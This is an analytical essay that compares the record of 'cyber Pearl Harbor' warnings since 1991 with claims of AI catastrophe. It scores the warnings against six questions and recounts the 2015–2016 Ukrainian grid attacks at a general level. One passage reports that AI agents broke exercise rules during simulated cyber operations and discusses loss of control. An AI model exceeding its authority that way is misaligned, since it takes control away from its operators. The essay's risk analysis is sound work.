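# Cyber Pearl Harbor warnings and what their record implies for claims of AI catastrophe

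## What "cyber Pearl Harbor" meant and which AI claims it is compared with

A "cyber Pearl Harbor" is a surprise cyberattack on a country's infrastructure that causes physical destruction, deaths and national paralysis. American officials and experts have warned of one since 1991, but no attack has yet fitted the description. The best-known definition comes from *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012), a speech that Leon Panetta, then US Secretary of Defense, gave to business executives in New York on October 11, 2012. He warned of several simultaneous attacks that would together "cause physical destruction and the loss of life" and "paralyze and shock the nation and create a new, profound sense of vulnerability".

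Commentators have since applied the phrase to artificial intelligence. In December 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, released a podcast episode titled *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026). Two months earlier Sean Lawson, a communication scholar who has long studied the cyber warnings, had made the comparison as a criticism. His paper *The Day After 2* (2026) argues that AI executives who rehearse for a catastrophe are replaying a script that cyber policy has followed for thirty years without success. If he is right, the poor record of the cyber warnings counts against the AI warnings too. How much it counts depends on what the cyber warnings predicted and which AI claim they are compared with.

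### The attack of 1941 and the attack Panetta described

Japan attacked the US fleet at the Pearl Harbor naval base in Hawaii on December 7, 1941, killing 2,403 people. Of these, 2,335 were service members and 68 were civilians, according to the National WWII Museum's *Pearl Harbor* (2017). The National Park Service's *National Pearl Harbor Remembrance Day* gives the same total, but its *People* page lists 2,390 dead, including 49 civilians. By either count, nearly all of the dead were service members.

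Panetta warned of derailed trains loaded with lethal chemicals, poisoned water in major cities and a power grid shut down across large parts of the country. His phrase keeps the surprise and shock of 1941 but replaces the fleet with a whole nation's civilian systems. That difference matters because a fleet sits in one place. John Arquilla, a professor of defense analysis, objected at the time that cyberspace has no "Battleship Row", no single point whose loss brings down the rest, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012). In Panetta's worst case, the cyberattacks also came "in combination with a physical attack on our country", a detail that people who repeat the phrase tend to omit.

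Researchers disagree about whether the phrase has had a steady meaning. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traced it through 25 years of American debate and found that it mostly meant catastrophic physical damage from attacks on infrastructure. Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, collected rival definitions and concluded that the term has no clear meaning. In 1998, one writer he cites described an "electronic Pearl Harbor" with blackouts, dead telephones and a looted treasury but no physical wreckage. Others use the phrase to mean the complacency of people who feel invulnerable.

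Straub's remedy is to consider three parts of the analogy separately: goal, event and impact. The goal is what the attacker wants, which in 1941 was to break the American will to fight. The event is a surprising, large-scale attack. The impact is the awakening that follows, and the historical case does not match the popular picture of it. Straub cites the political scientist John Mueller, who calls the damage at Pearl Harbor a "military inconvenience" and holds that the shock had the opposite effect to the one Japan hoped for.

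The split is useful, but it also shows how a loose definition can make a failed prediction look correct. Five of the seven incidents on which Straub tests his scheme are data breaches, at Yahoo, Equifax, Marriott, Sony and the US government's personnel office. The director of the National Security Agency had called the Sony breach a cyber Pearl Harbor. The warning has come true many times if stolen files count, but no attack has matched Panetta's description. The strict reading is the fair one to apply to officials, because the threat of death and destruction made their warning frightening. Experts also doubted that part of the warning. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, told The Christian Science Monitor that it was easy to imagine a surprise cyberattack but not one that killed a lot of people.

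### Espionage, disruption and destruction

Asking what an intruder does after getting in clears up much of the confusion. In espionage, the intruder copies information and leaves the system running. The breach of the personnel office, which Straub describes as probably the work of the Chinese government, began in 2012 and went unnoticed until 2014. The intruders took 21.5 million files from background investigations. This was a serious loss for a government with spies to protect, but no office had to close because of it.

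In disruption, the intruder stops a service or ruins data, and the owner can recover with time and money. Panetta gave two examples from the months before his speech. Attackers had flooded the websites of large American banks with traffic, so customers could not reach them. A virus called Shamoon had overwritten the data on more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which had to replace them. Panetta called Shamoon probably the most destructive attack on the private sector to date, but the damage was confined to computers.

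Destruction means that machinery breaks or people get hurt. The standard example is Stuxnet, software that American and Israeli intelligence agencies built to damage the centrifuges of Iran's nuclear program. According to Straub, it changed the commands sent to the machines while sending back false readings, so everything looked normal until a centrifuge failed.

Stuxnet worked because it reached an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. Control systems open breakers (the switches that cut the current on a power line), start pumps and set the speed of turbines. Someone who breaks into one may be able to turn equipment off or run it until it fails, rather than just read email as they could on an office network. The warnings focus on control systems because they are used throughout critical infrastructure, the systems a society cannot do without, such as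 power, water, hospitals, banking and telecommunications.

Panetta said that foreign intruders had already got into some American control systems. This can be pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime in order to disrupt it later. Pre-positioning is hard to tell from espionage because the intruder has so far done nothing except stay in the network. An official who finds an intruder in a power company's network has evidence that the intruder could disrupt it, but has to guess whether they intend to.

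The threshold for serious harm is partly a matter of choice. *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse* quotes the computer scientist Dorothy Denning's 2000 testimony to Congress, in which she reserved "cyberterrorism" for attacks that do real violence or cause great fear, and excluded those that are "mainly a costly nuisance". But her examples of cyberterrorism included severe economic loss along with deaths, explosions and plane crashes. An attack that cost billions but damaged no machinery could therefore meet Denning's test without meeting Panetta's.

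The same distinctions help in interpreting current events. In November 2026, a run of outages hit American airlines, banks and software companies, while hackers got into several federal agencies. Adam Segal, who directs the Council on Foreign Relations' program on cyberspace policy, said on the council's podcast that some of the intrusions looked to him like data theft or other espionage. Many of the outages, he said, seemed to be caused by the companies themselves as they rushed to patch flaws that AI tools had found. He saw no sign so far of an attempt to take out critical infrastructure, but said investigators were still working out who was behind the intrusions and that Iranian hackers, if involved, would be more interested in disruption.

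### Three kinds of AI claim

"AI catastrophe" is a looser term than "cyber Pearl Harbor". It can mean mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or extinction, and the people who warn of it describe at least three ways it could happen.

In one, people use AI to carry out a destructive attack, which specialists call misuse. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning of this (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*). According to the Israeli news site ynet, in *ענקיות הטכנולוגיה באזהרה משותפת* ("Technology giants in a joint warning"), the signatories predicted a wave of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, water facilities and internet infrastructure, perhaps within months, because AI reduces the skill, time and money that a complex attack takes. Of the AI claims,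 this one most resembles the cyber Pearl Harbor. People still choose the targets, the targets are the same, and only the tool has changed, so the cyber record bears on it directly. But misuse covers more than hacking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) discusses engineered pandemics early in its account of misuse, and decades of cyberattacks are poor evidence about those.

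Harm can also come from an AI system that does something nobody asked for. An AI agent, which uses tools to carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human direction, can exceed its authority along the way. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded dozens of cases in which AI systems broke the rules of an exercise during more than a hundred simulated cyber operations, according to a Reuters report relayed by ynet. Operators can still notice such behaviour and shut the agent down, and the damage may be anything from trivial to grave.

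Loss of control begins when people can no longer shut the system down. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Q&A* (2026), describes it as models diverging from authorized constraints to the point where a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the result. An agent that exceeds its authority fits the first half of that description, but the second half distinguishes loss of control from a bad incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses a stricter definition from an international review of AI safety, which requires that "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Even if regaining control were impossible, humanity would not necessarily go extinct and might survive with little influence over how the world is run.

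*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a review of 130 earlier works by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, sorts such events into three degrees of severity. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Because Apollo uses "loss of control" for all three, a reader who hears that it "has already happened" may mistakenly picture the strict kind. From here on, this report uses the phrase only for situations that the operators cannot stop or correct.

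The best-known warning about the most extreme outcome, human extinction, is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023. Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science.

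The sentence mentions extinction but not how it would happen. Misuse could in principle cause it, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an engineered pandemic could threaten humanity's existence. But the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points to loss of control. In it, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, distinguishes "immediate" risks such as malicious use from the risk that future AIs could themselves threaten human existence. Because of the press release, the statement belongs with the claims about loss of control.

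Hendrycks and colleagues list four sources of catastrophe, adding competitive races and organizational accidents to malicious use and "rogue AIs". But a race or a careless laboratory could lead to any of the three kinds of harm. For a comparison with cyberattacks, it is more useful to divide the claims by who chooses the harmful act and whether anyone can still stop it, because these determine which past cases are relevant. For example, an agent breaking out of a test is evidence that agents exceed their authority, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have switched it off.

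### Six questions for a warning

Lawson and Middleton complained that claims about a cyber Pearl Harbor were often vague about who would attack and short of evidence. One can turn complaints like these into questions and put them to any warning, about cyberattacks or about AI:

1. Does the speaker define the outcome, so that people could agree afterwards on whether it had happened?
2. Does the speaker give a date?
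3. Does the speaker give a probability?
4. Does the speaker show each causal step between the first event and the final harm?
5. Can outsiders inspect the evidence?
6. What does the speaker gain if people believe the warning?

A warning can do badly on all six and still come true. What it loses is the possibility of anyone scoring it.

Panetta's speech does fairly well on the first question. Deaths and physical destruction can be counted, although "paralyze" leaves open how much of the country would have to stop, and for how long. The speech gave no date. Panetta conveyed urgency by calling 2012 "a pre-9/11 moment", but he was still giving the warning seven years later, as Lawson and Middleton noted in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor?* (2019). Some of the AI warnings do set a deadline. Lawson quotes an October 2026 report by the news outlet Axios that AI companies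 expect a major catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, within 6 to 12 months, a prediction that can be checked by the end of 2027.

Panetta also gave no probability. He said the attack "could" happen, which is compatible with one chance in ten and with one in a million, and those odds would justify very different budgets. Some warnings about AI have the same weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the review that Bengio led, lists the lack of uncertainty estimates among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds "weak plausibility", a conclusion that events could hardly refute, though people can argue with it.

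Panetta offered to explain how the attack "could unfold" and then went straight from control of "critical switches" to derailed trains and a dark grid. He did not explain why the operators would fail to take over by hand, why the backups would fail, or how a number of local accidents would add up to a paralyzed nation. The attack might stall at any of these causal steps. The corresponding chain for loss of control of AI has at least three links, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and somebody must have deployed it where it has the access and permissions to do damage.

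Others could examine Aramco's ruined computers, but he gave no details of the "specific instances" of intrusion into American control systems, so his listeners had to take those on trust.

Both Panetta's warning and the 2023 AI statement drew suspicion that they served the speakers' interests. Panetta told his audience that his department was spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity, and he urged Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. John Robb, a former Air Force pilot who writes about warfare, dismissed the phrase in The Christian Science Monitor as "just a funding term". When the AI statement appeared, the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), raised the question of whether it was a marketing ploy. A speaker's interest is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, since the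 people who know most about a danger often work for the institutions that stand to gain from the alarm. Interests may also differ among the signatories, who included Sam Altman, the head of a company that sells AI, and Hinton, an emeritus professor.

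## How the cyber warnings were built, from 1991 to 2024

Most of the cyber warnings reached the public in a similar way. Somebody imagined an attack, a large number made the danger look as if it had been measured, a senior official presented it to an audience, and the press repeated what the official said. This pattern took most of the 1990s to develop.

The warnings began with a scenario. In June 1991 Winn Schwartau, a computer security analyst who held no public office, warned a House subcommittee of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". He went on to publish several books, one of which carries an endorsement from Robert Steele, a former spy, who credits the testimony with leading the White House to set up a task force on critical infrastructure. Endorsements are advertising, so this is weak evidence that the testimony had that effect, but senators were using the same phrase within a few years.

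The evidence lagged behind the warnings, as Senate staff admitted in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Security in Cyberspace* (1996). They wrote that "little data has been assembled to provide a reliable assessment" of the threat, and blamed intelligence agencies for not collecting any and businesses for not reporting break-ins. Their next paragraph nevertheless called what was known "extremely disturbing", because technology would give a "bad actor" many ways to disrupt infrastructure. The staff had little evidence about whether anyone intended to do so.

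### How 500 reports became 250,000 intrusions

In May 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audited the federal government for Congress, published a report on computer break-ins at the Department of Defense. Its main example was a 1994 break-in at the Air Force's Rome Labs by two young British men. One of them, Richard Pryce, was 16. He later pleaded guilty to minor charges and paid a £1,200 fine, and prosecutors dropped the case against his partner.

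The auditors also quoted an estimate from the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency that hackers had intruded on Defense Department computers 250,000 times in 1995. George Smith, an early critic of the warnings, examined the figure in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in the fall of 1998. He wrote that the figure had by then appeared hundreds of times in magazines, newspapers and reports.

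Nobody had counted 250,000 of anything. The agency had received about 500 reports of incidents in 1995. It believed that people reported only 0.2 percent of intrusions, or one in every 500, so it scaled the reports up:

500 reports ÷ 0.002 = 250,000 intrusions

The method is sound in principle, and people estimate unreported crime in a similar way. But the answer depends almost entirely on the reporting rate. If people had reported 2 percent of intrusions, the same 500 reports would imply 25,000 intrusions, and at 20 percent they would imply 2,500. A newspaper reader who saw the total without the 500 reports could not have known how much it depended on that rate.

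The estimate also depends on what counted as a report. Smith cites Kevin Ziese, who had run the inquiry into the Rome Labs break-ins and dismissed the figure as bogus in January 1998. Ziese said that the agency's original number included mistakes by legitimate users and harmless probes with "finger", a command for looking up someone's name and sometimes a work address or telephone number. Because the estimate multiplied the 500 reports, each harmless lookup among them would have added 500 intrusions to the total.

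Later accounts repeated the 250,000 figure without its caveats. In January 1998 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *War in Cyberspace* presented it as a count of attacks, more than half of them successful, and then cited a figure of 500,000. A Pentagon spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, acknowledged at a press conference that year that the 250,000 was an estimate.

Some people inside the government knew how little data they had. In April 1997, Brooks, an adviser to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told Government Executive (1997) that the country needed a national center to record and assess incidents. "How many real accidents happen out there?" he asked. He wanted to know what was normal before anyone decided that the country was under attack. By then, the press had been printing an annual total of incidents for almost a year.

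### The Marsh commission and Eligible Receiver

The warnings gained official standing in October 1997, when the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection published its report. The commission, known as the Marsh commission after its chairman, Robert Marsh, covered eight sectors, including electrical power, banking, water and the emergency services. Within weeks, the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the findings, published as *The Role of Computer Security in Protecting U.S. Infrastructures* (1997).

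The incidents on record at the time were much smaller than the scenario. Air & Space Forces Magazine's article on the commission describes a disgruntled employee who disabled a California refinery's emergency alert system in 1992, so it could not warn its neighbors of a toxic release. In 1996 a hacker flooded a New York internet provider with traffic and practically cut off about 7,000 customers for a week. In 1997 a young Swede jammed the 911 emergency lines in Miami, and a Swedish court fined him the equivalent of $345. Any of these incidents could have killed someone, and the refinery case could have killed several people. But none came close to paralyzing a nation, and the same article included former senator Sam Nunn's talk of an "electronic Pearl Harbor".

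In June 1997, in a secret exercise called Eligible Receiver 97, an NSA team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba who were trying to force the United States to change its policies. The fullest public account, *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018), draws on declassified papers and was a project of the National Security Archive, a nongovernmental research group in Washington.

The exercise mixed simulated attacks with real ones, and much of the later confusion comes from losing track of which were real. The team's attack on the power grids and 911 lines of eight American cities, which set the scene for the rest of the exercise, was a tabletop game, according to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*. The team did actually break into US Pacific Command's computers, using ordinary equipment and tools from the internet, and Martelle writes that this seriously degraded the military's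 ability to command its forces. The exercise also had a physical side, in which role-players hijacked a ship, and a story about hostages at satellite tracking stations.

Martelle says that the team also "demonstrated the ability to compromise civilian infrastructure networks", which sounds like more than a tabletop game, but in the planning document he published, the attacks on power systems are fictional events. Even if the team did show that it could enter a utility's network, that would not have shown that it could turn off a city's lights and keep them off.

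Martelle reports that officials briefed the Marsh commission's writers on the results. The public heard about them mainly from John Hamre, then Deputy Secretary of Defense. According to *Designing Digital Defenses* (1998), he told a NATO conference in Vienna in June 1998 that 35 people with off-the-shelf computers and software from the internet had spent three months finding out whether they could disrupt American infrastructure. "We didn't let them take down the power system," he said, "but they could have done it."

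A month later he told the story again to a meeting of corporate technology chiefs in Aspen. This time he said the Pentagon had made the team "prove that they knew how to do it", but he did not describe the proof (Hamre, 1998, *DoD Speech to Fortune 500 Chief Information Officers Forum*).

Hamre did explain why he thought the country was exposed. Utilities controlled remote switches, valves and pumps through commercial computer systems, and to save money they were moving those systems onto internet-based networks that nobody had designed to be secure. This was a real weakness that outsiders could check, and it gave reason to think an attacker might get in, but Hamre's explanation didn't cover how operators would respond. He was also open about his purpose, telling the executives "I'm campaigning here" before urging them to adopt encryption in their own companies.

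Other people then retold the story. Adams (1998), who ran a company called Infrastructure Defense, described the exercise in a talk at the US Information Agency that August. In his version, a foreign government had hired 35 hackers. After the great blackout of August 2003, a reader wrote to the blog Defense Tech that the team had gained "the capability to shut off the power in nine major cities". The blog printed this in *So, was the great blackout of '03 a sign that Osama is about to shut down the power grid?* (2003), alongside a journalist's view that such an attack was very difficult and getting harder. E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* said that the team had "cracked critical infrastructure systems", and that the exercise had become "something of a cyber legend" while its details stayed secret. A reader who saw only the later versions could easily believe that hackers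 had once gained control of the power in nine cities.

### Smith's objections and the officials' reply

Smith had two main complaints about the warnings. The first was secrecy, which Eligible Receiver illustrated. The Pentagon asked people to believe that 35 government employees with store-bought computers could black out the country, but refused to show how because the information was sensitive. Smith contrasted this with the internet, where people publicly tested and debated even obscure software flaws within days. Until the Pentagon became more open, he wrote, its claims deserved "a high degree of skepticism".

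Smith could examine one part of the exercise because officials had talked about it. The team had assumed that mass emails saying the 911 system had failed would make everybody call 911 at once and crash it. Smith replied that people would more likely hear of a real failure from television, that many internet users already recognized hoaxes, and that many of the inner-city residents who relied on 911 were not online. An NSA representative still maintained that a handful of people could probably do it. Because the steps were public, Smith could identify several places where the attack might fail in a single paragraph, but nobody outside could do the same for the power grid.

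Smith's second complaint was that the people who knew most about the danger tended to work for the government or sell security products. In January 1997 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended an immediate investment of $580 million in private research on computer security. Duane Andrews, a primary author of that report, was executive vice president of SAIC, a company that sold computer security and advice on information warfare. Smith wanted the threat assessed by an independent group with no financial ties to the industry and no secret findings.

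The officials answered that the weaknesses were real but that the details were too sensitive to publish. They were also guarded about who the attackers might be. In June 1998 testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, CIA director George Tenet reminded senators that a classified briefing the day before had covered in some detail who would consider attacking the country's computers. So lawmakers had heard more than the public about possible attackers, but from the agencies issuing the warnings.

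They could also point to a recent break-in. In February 1998 Hamre had announced that the Department of Defense seemed to be under cyberattack, and investigators traced the intrusions to teenagers in California and Israel. Ziese dismissed the culprits as "ankle-biters", but Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's infrastructure protection center, asked whether it shouldn't scare people that children were getting this far, OODA Loop reported. His concern was reasonable, since a hostile government would have more skill and patience than a 16-year-old.

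The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a briefing that the teenagers' intrusions had "confirmed" the findings of Eligible Receiver. But the findings at the top of their list were unresolved legal questions and the lack of an effective warning system, which concerned the Pentagon's ability to notice and handle an intrusion. The intrusions could confirm that Air Force computers were poorly defended, but they provided almost no evidence about the power grid.

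Twenty years later, each side looks right on a different point. The declassified papers support the officials on military networks. Keith Abernethy, who chose the NSA team's targets, recalled that the defenders were "on the run by the third day" although his side had used only about 30 percent of what it had prepared. Smith also underestimated governments. He argued that viruses had shown no use as weapons and that a military would struggle to hire people to write them, a view that Stuxnet later disproved.

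The public still has little evidence beyond Hamre's word for the claim about the grid, however. The secrecy also frustrated some of the people who believed most strongly in the danger. Michael Sare, who led the NSA team, filed requests himself to get the papers released, and Martelle quotes Abernethy as blaming "politics and agendas" for the delay. That makes it harder to accept that the evidence was withheld only to keep it from attackers.

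### From Panetta to the British warning of 2024

By 2011 officials could make the Pearl Harbor comparison without an exercise or a statistic to support it. At the Senate hearing that year on his nomination as Secretary of Defense, Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, said that the next Pearl Harbor "could very well be a cyberattack" that crippled the electrical grid and the financial system (*Is Cyberattack the Next Pearl Harbor?*, 2016). In a New York speech the next year, he said that a cyberattack by a state or an extremist group could be as destructive as the attacks of September 11, 2001. Richelson's *Cyberspace and U.S. National Security* presents this line alongside the Pearl Harbor warning.

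US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations in computer networks, paid for a book about the analogy. In the introduction to *Cyber Analogies*, Goldman and Arquilla (2014) call a "mass-disruptive attack" a "growing possibility" that current defenses could not handle. Arquilla is the professor who had objected to Panetta's phrase in 2012. He and Goldman give seven reasons for their worry, including a shortage of trained people, unclear lines of authority, and companies that hide their break-ins. All seven describe weaknesses in American defenses and leave out what an enemy wants or has tried to do, an omission Senate staff had also made in 1996.

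The book is more careful than the speeches in other respects. Its editors point out that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor when its relations with the United States were at their lowest, so the attack hardly came without warning. They also compare cyberattacks with air power. Bombing a country's cities and industry has mostly disappointed the people who ordered it, they write, while aircraft supporting armies and fleets transformed warfare. If cyberattacks follow that pattern, the feared strike on a whole society may matter less than attacks that accompany ordinary military operations.

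In CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Lewis writes that for over a decade people had predicted every year that terrorists and other nonstate groups would acquire the most advanced cyber capabilities in two or three years. Forecasters who move a seemingly testable deadline forward each year never have to admit that it has passed.

The label also became easier to apply after the fact. In *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't*, Lawson and Valeriano (2020) wrote that people had announced the cyber Pearl Harbor's arrival twice within two months, though by Panetta's definition "such a grand event would be tough to miss".

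In November 2024, before the British minister Pat McFadden spoke at a NATO conference in London, newspapers reported that he would say Vladimir Putin was ready to "cripple Britain" with cyberattacks. According to Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024), he made the milder claim that Russia could "turn off the lights for millions", while discussing Russia's attacks on Ukraine. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, could not tell whether McFadden had toned down his remarks after criticism or journalists had misreported them.

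### Who drove the warnings

Lawson and Middleton studied the phrase in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* using rhetorical and content analysis. They concluded that government officials did most to drive the concern between 1991 and 2016, while news media passed on their claims uncritically. Hamre and Panetta fit this account well, as does the 250,000 figure, which began in a Pentagon agency and gained authority from government auditors.

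People outside government also gave the warnings some of their authority. Schwartau was a private analyst when he introduced the phrase. At a U.S. Senate hearing in June 1998, a senator recalled that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had thought "massive coordinated attacks on our infrastructure are possible" and that it might take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to wake people up. The senator then spoke as if an attack were coming, saying that the country could not wait for "such an electronic Pearl Harbor".

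Officials also picked up false information from the press. In December 1996 the FBI's magazine for police officers ran an article describing several alarming computer viruses, all taken from a computer magazine's April Fool's column. The FBI had sent it to 55,000 law enforcement professionals before anyone corrected it. A government commission whose members included former CIA directors printed a warning about another nonexistent virus. Smith found both cases, and they suggest that many of the officials who repeated such claims believed them.

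The press also reported doubts about the warnings, and not all officials agreed with them. The Wall Street Journal carried Ziese's "ankle-biters" remark in 1998, and the Christian Science Monitor gave space to several doubters in 2012. Lawson and Middleton themselves note in C4ISRNET that James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress before the 2016 election that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat.

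Lawson and Middleton think the warnings continued because politicians who need public attention find fear hard to resist, and assume that if a little works, more will work better. Lewis writes that a man who wrote one of the first reports, in the 1990s, was once asked why he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor when it was clear that none was coming. The man replied that he had hoped to scare people into action. Lewis does not name him, so nobody can check the story, and one man's motive is weak evidence about everyone else's. Still, it describes a warning that its writer meant as a call to action, so scoring it as a forecast would be a mistake, though one he had encouraged.

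The table applies the questions from the previous section to six of the warnings. The marks cover only the passages quoted or described above.

| Warning | Outcome defined? | Date? | Probability? | Causal steps? | Evidence open? | What the speaker stood to gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate staff, 1996 | No | No | No | No | No; staff admitted they had little data | Attention for the subcommittee's inquiry | The Marsh commission reported in 1997 |
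| Hamre, 1998 | Partly: loss of the national power system | No | No | Partly: control systems on insecure networks | No; classified | Support for the Pentagon's security policy | A joint cyber defense task force that December; no cyberattack took down the US power system |
| Panetta, 2011 | Partly: a crippled grid and financial system | No | No; "could very well" | No | None offered | Senate confirmation | He became Secretary of Defense and repeated the warning; no such attack |
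| Panetta, 2012 | Mostly: deaths, destruction, paralysis | No | No; "could" | No | Partly: Aramco yes, US intrusions no | Money for his department and a bill in Congress | He renewed the warning in 2019; no such attack |
| Goldman and Arquilla, 2014 | No; "mass-disruptive" | No | No; "growing possibility" | Partly: seven gaps in defense | Partly | Cyber Command, which paid for the book, hoped to grow nearly fivefold | Russia's 2016 operations against the US election took a different form |
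| McFadden, 2024 | Partly: lights out for millions | No | No; "could" | No | Partly: the attacks on Ukraine are public | Support for NATO's cyber defense | Criticism within days; no such blackout in Britain |

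## What it takes to black out a power grid

In 2024, Pat McFadden warned that Russia could turn off the lights for millions. Russian hackers had already caused three confirmed power outages in Ukraine, as Tomlinson reports in *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again*. The first, in December 2015, cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

Investigators' long published accounts of these attacks include many of the causal steps that Hamre and Panetta left out. They show that turning off the power over a wide area, and keeping it off, is much harder than getting into a power company's computers, which is fairly easy.

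### From an office computer to a circuit breaker

A power company usually runs two computer networks. The office network handles things like email and accounts. The control network links a control room to the substations, which hold the breakers and the transformers that change the voltage. An intruder often starts in the office network, because anyone can email the company's staff, and then looks for a way into the control network.

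Specialists divide such an attack into two stages, following a model that Michael Assante and Robert Lee published in 2015 through SANS, a security training organization. In the first stage, the intruder breaks in, steals passwords and finds a route to the control network. In the second, the intruder works out how to make the equipment misbehave, builds and tests any tools this requires, installs them and uses them. An intruder who has finished only the first stage has not yet attacked the control system, and the intrusions that Panetta mentioned in 2012 had apparently gone no further.

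The first stage, breaking in, is much the same at a power company as at a bank. In *Anatomy of an attack*, a study of the second Ukrainian blackout, Slowik (2018) wrote that even a junior security tester would recognize the methods the attackers used to get in.

The second stage depends on the particular plant. A command to open a breaker has to reach the right device in a format that the device accepts, and those formats differ between manufacturers and regions. Slowik notes that two of the four formats used in the second blackout are used mostly in Europe and parts of the Middle East and Asia, while North American grids typically use another one for the same job. An attacker therefore can't use a tool that worked in Kyiv on Chicago's grid without adapting it. The attacker also has to learn which breakers matter and what the operators will see when one opens.

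Breaking a machine takes even more knowledge. Stuxnet was the first well-documented case of a cyberattack destroying industrial equipment. Two governments built it to damage one type of centrifuge in Iran's nuclear program. To do that unnoticed, they must have known what would make that centrifuge fail and what its operators expected to see.

### December 2015: three companies in half an hour

The fullest public account of the first Ukrainian blackout is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the center through which North American electricity companies share information about threats. The two organizations concluded that the attackers had been inside the Ukrainian companies' networks for more than six months. The attackers got in by emailing infected Word and Excel files to office staff, then stole passwords and used the companies' own remote-access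 connections to reach the control networks.

The three companies ran their grids with three different control programs, so the attackers had to learn each one. They also prepared corrupted software for the devices that passed commands from the control rooms to the substations. E-ISAC and SANS were highly confident that the attackers had tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

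On the afternoon of December 23, the attackers struck all three companies within half an hour. They took over the operators' computers, locked the operators out and opened the breakers using the normal control screens. Investigators found malicious software at every company. E-ISAC and SANS concluded that it had helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery, but that people had opened the breakers by remote control. Some early reports had blamed the software for the outage.

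Much of the attackers' remaining effort went into keeping the power off. They erased computers in the control rooms and ruined the devices that relayed commands to the substations, a step that E-ISAC and SANS call "blowing the bridges". Without those devices, operators could not switch the substations back on remotely even if they recovered their computers. At one or more companies, the attackers also cut the backup power to the company's buildings and flooded a call center with thousands of calls, so customers could not get through.

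The companies responded by switching to manual operation, working the equipment directly instead of from a control room. Kyivoblenergo, which serves the region around Kyiv, reported that its substations were disconnected for three hours. SecurityWeek reported outages of up to six hours. Their control systems took longer to recover. When the US Department of Homeland Security reported on the attack two months later, the companies were still running their networks under constraints.

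The number of substations is less certain. E-ISAC and SANS give at least 27 across the three companies and say the true figure is probably higher. If Kyivoblenergo was right that it alone lost 30, the total was at least 30.

The analysts rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached a very small share of the country's customers, though they said the companies themselves would probably call it high or critical. Both ratings are fair, but warnings of national paralysis should be judged by the effect on the whole country. The attack proved that hackers could turn off electricity, which until then had featured only in exercises and speeches. Hamre's account had left out the operators' response, and in Ukraine the operators restored power the same day.

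### December 2016: a failed attempt to break equipment

Less than a year later the attackers came back with software that could operate breakers by itself. The Slovak security company ESET named it Industroyer, and the American company Dragos named it CRASHOVERRIDE. It was the first publicly known malware built to disrupt a power grid. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, linked the people who used it to Sandworm, the Russian military intelligence group that researchers hold responsible for the 2015 blackout.

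Slowik reconstructed the timetable from computer logs. The attackers may have sent their first infected emails as early as January 2016, weeks after the first blackout, and were in the office network by October at the latest. They reached the control network at the start of December and spent several days in the middle of the month surveying it and checking their access. Then they copied Industroyer onto the machines that could communicate with the substation's equipment and set it to act at a fixed time.

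A substation in Kyiv lost power at 23:53 on December 17. In slides on the attack, Slowik (2018) records that the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. One part of Industroyer was set to start on December 20, and the attackers had finished writing it before the first outage, so they had evidently already planned a second round.

The blackout was small for perhaps a year of work. Slowik at first called its direct effects "rather unimpressive", given what the software could do. He later argued that the attacker had meant the blackout only as the first step. "The attacker was looking to do more than turn the lights off," he says in Information Professionals Association's *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*.

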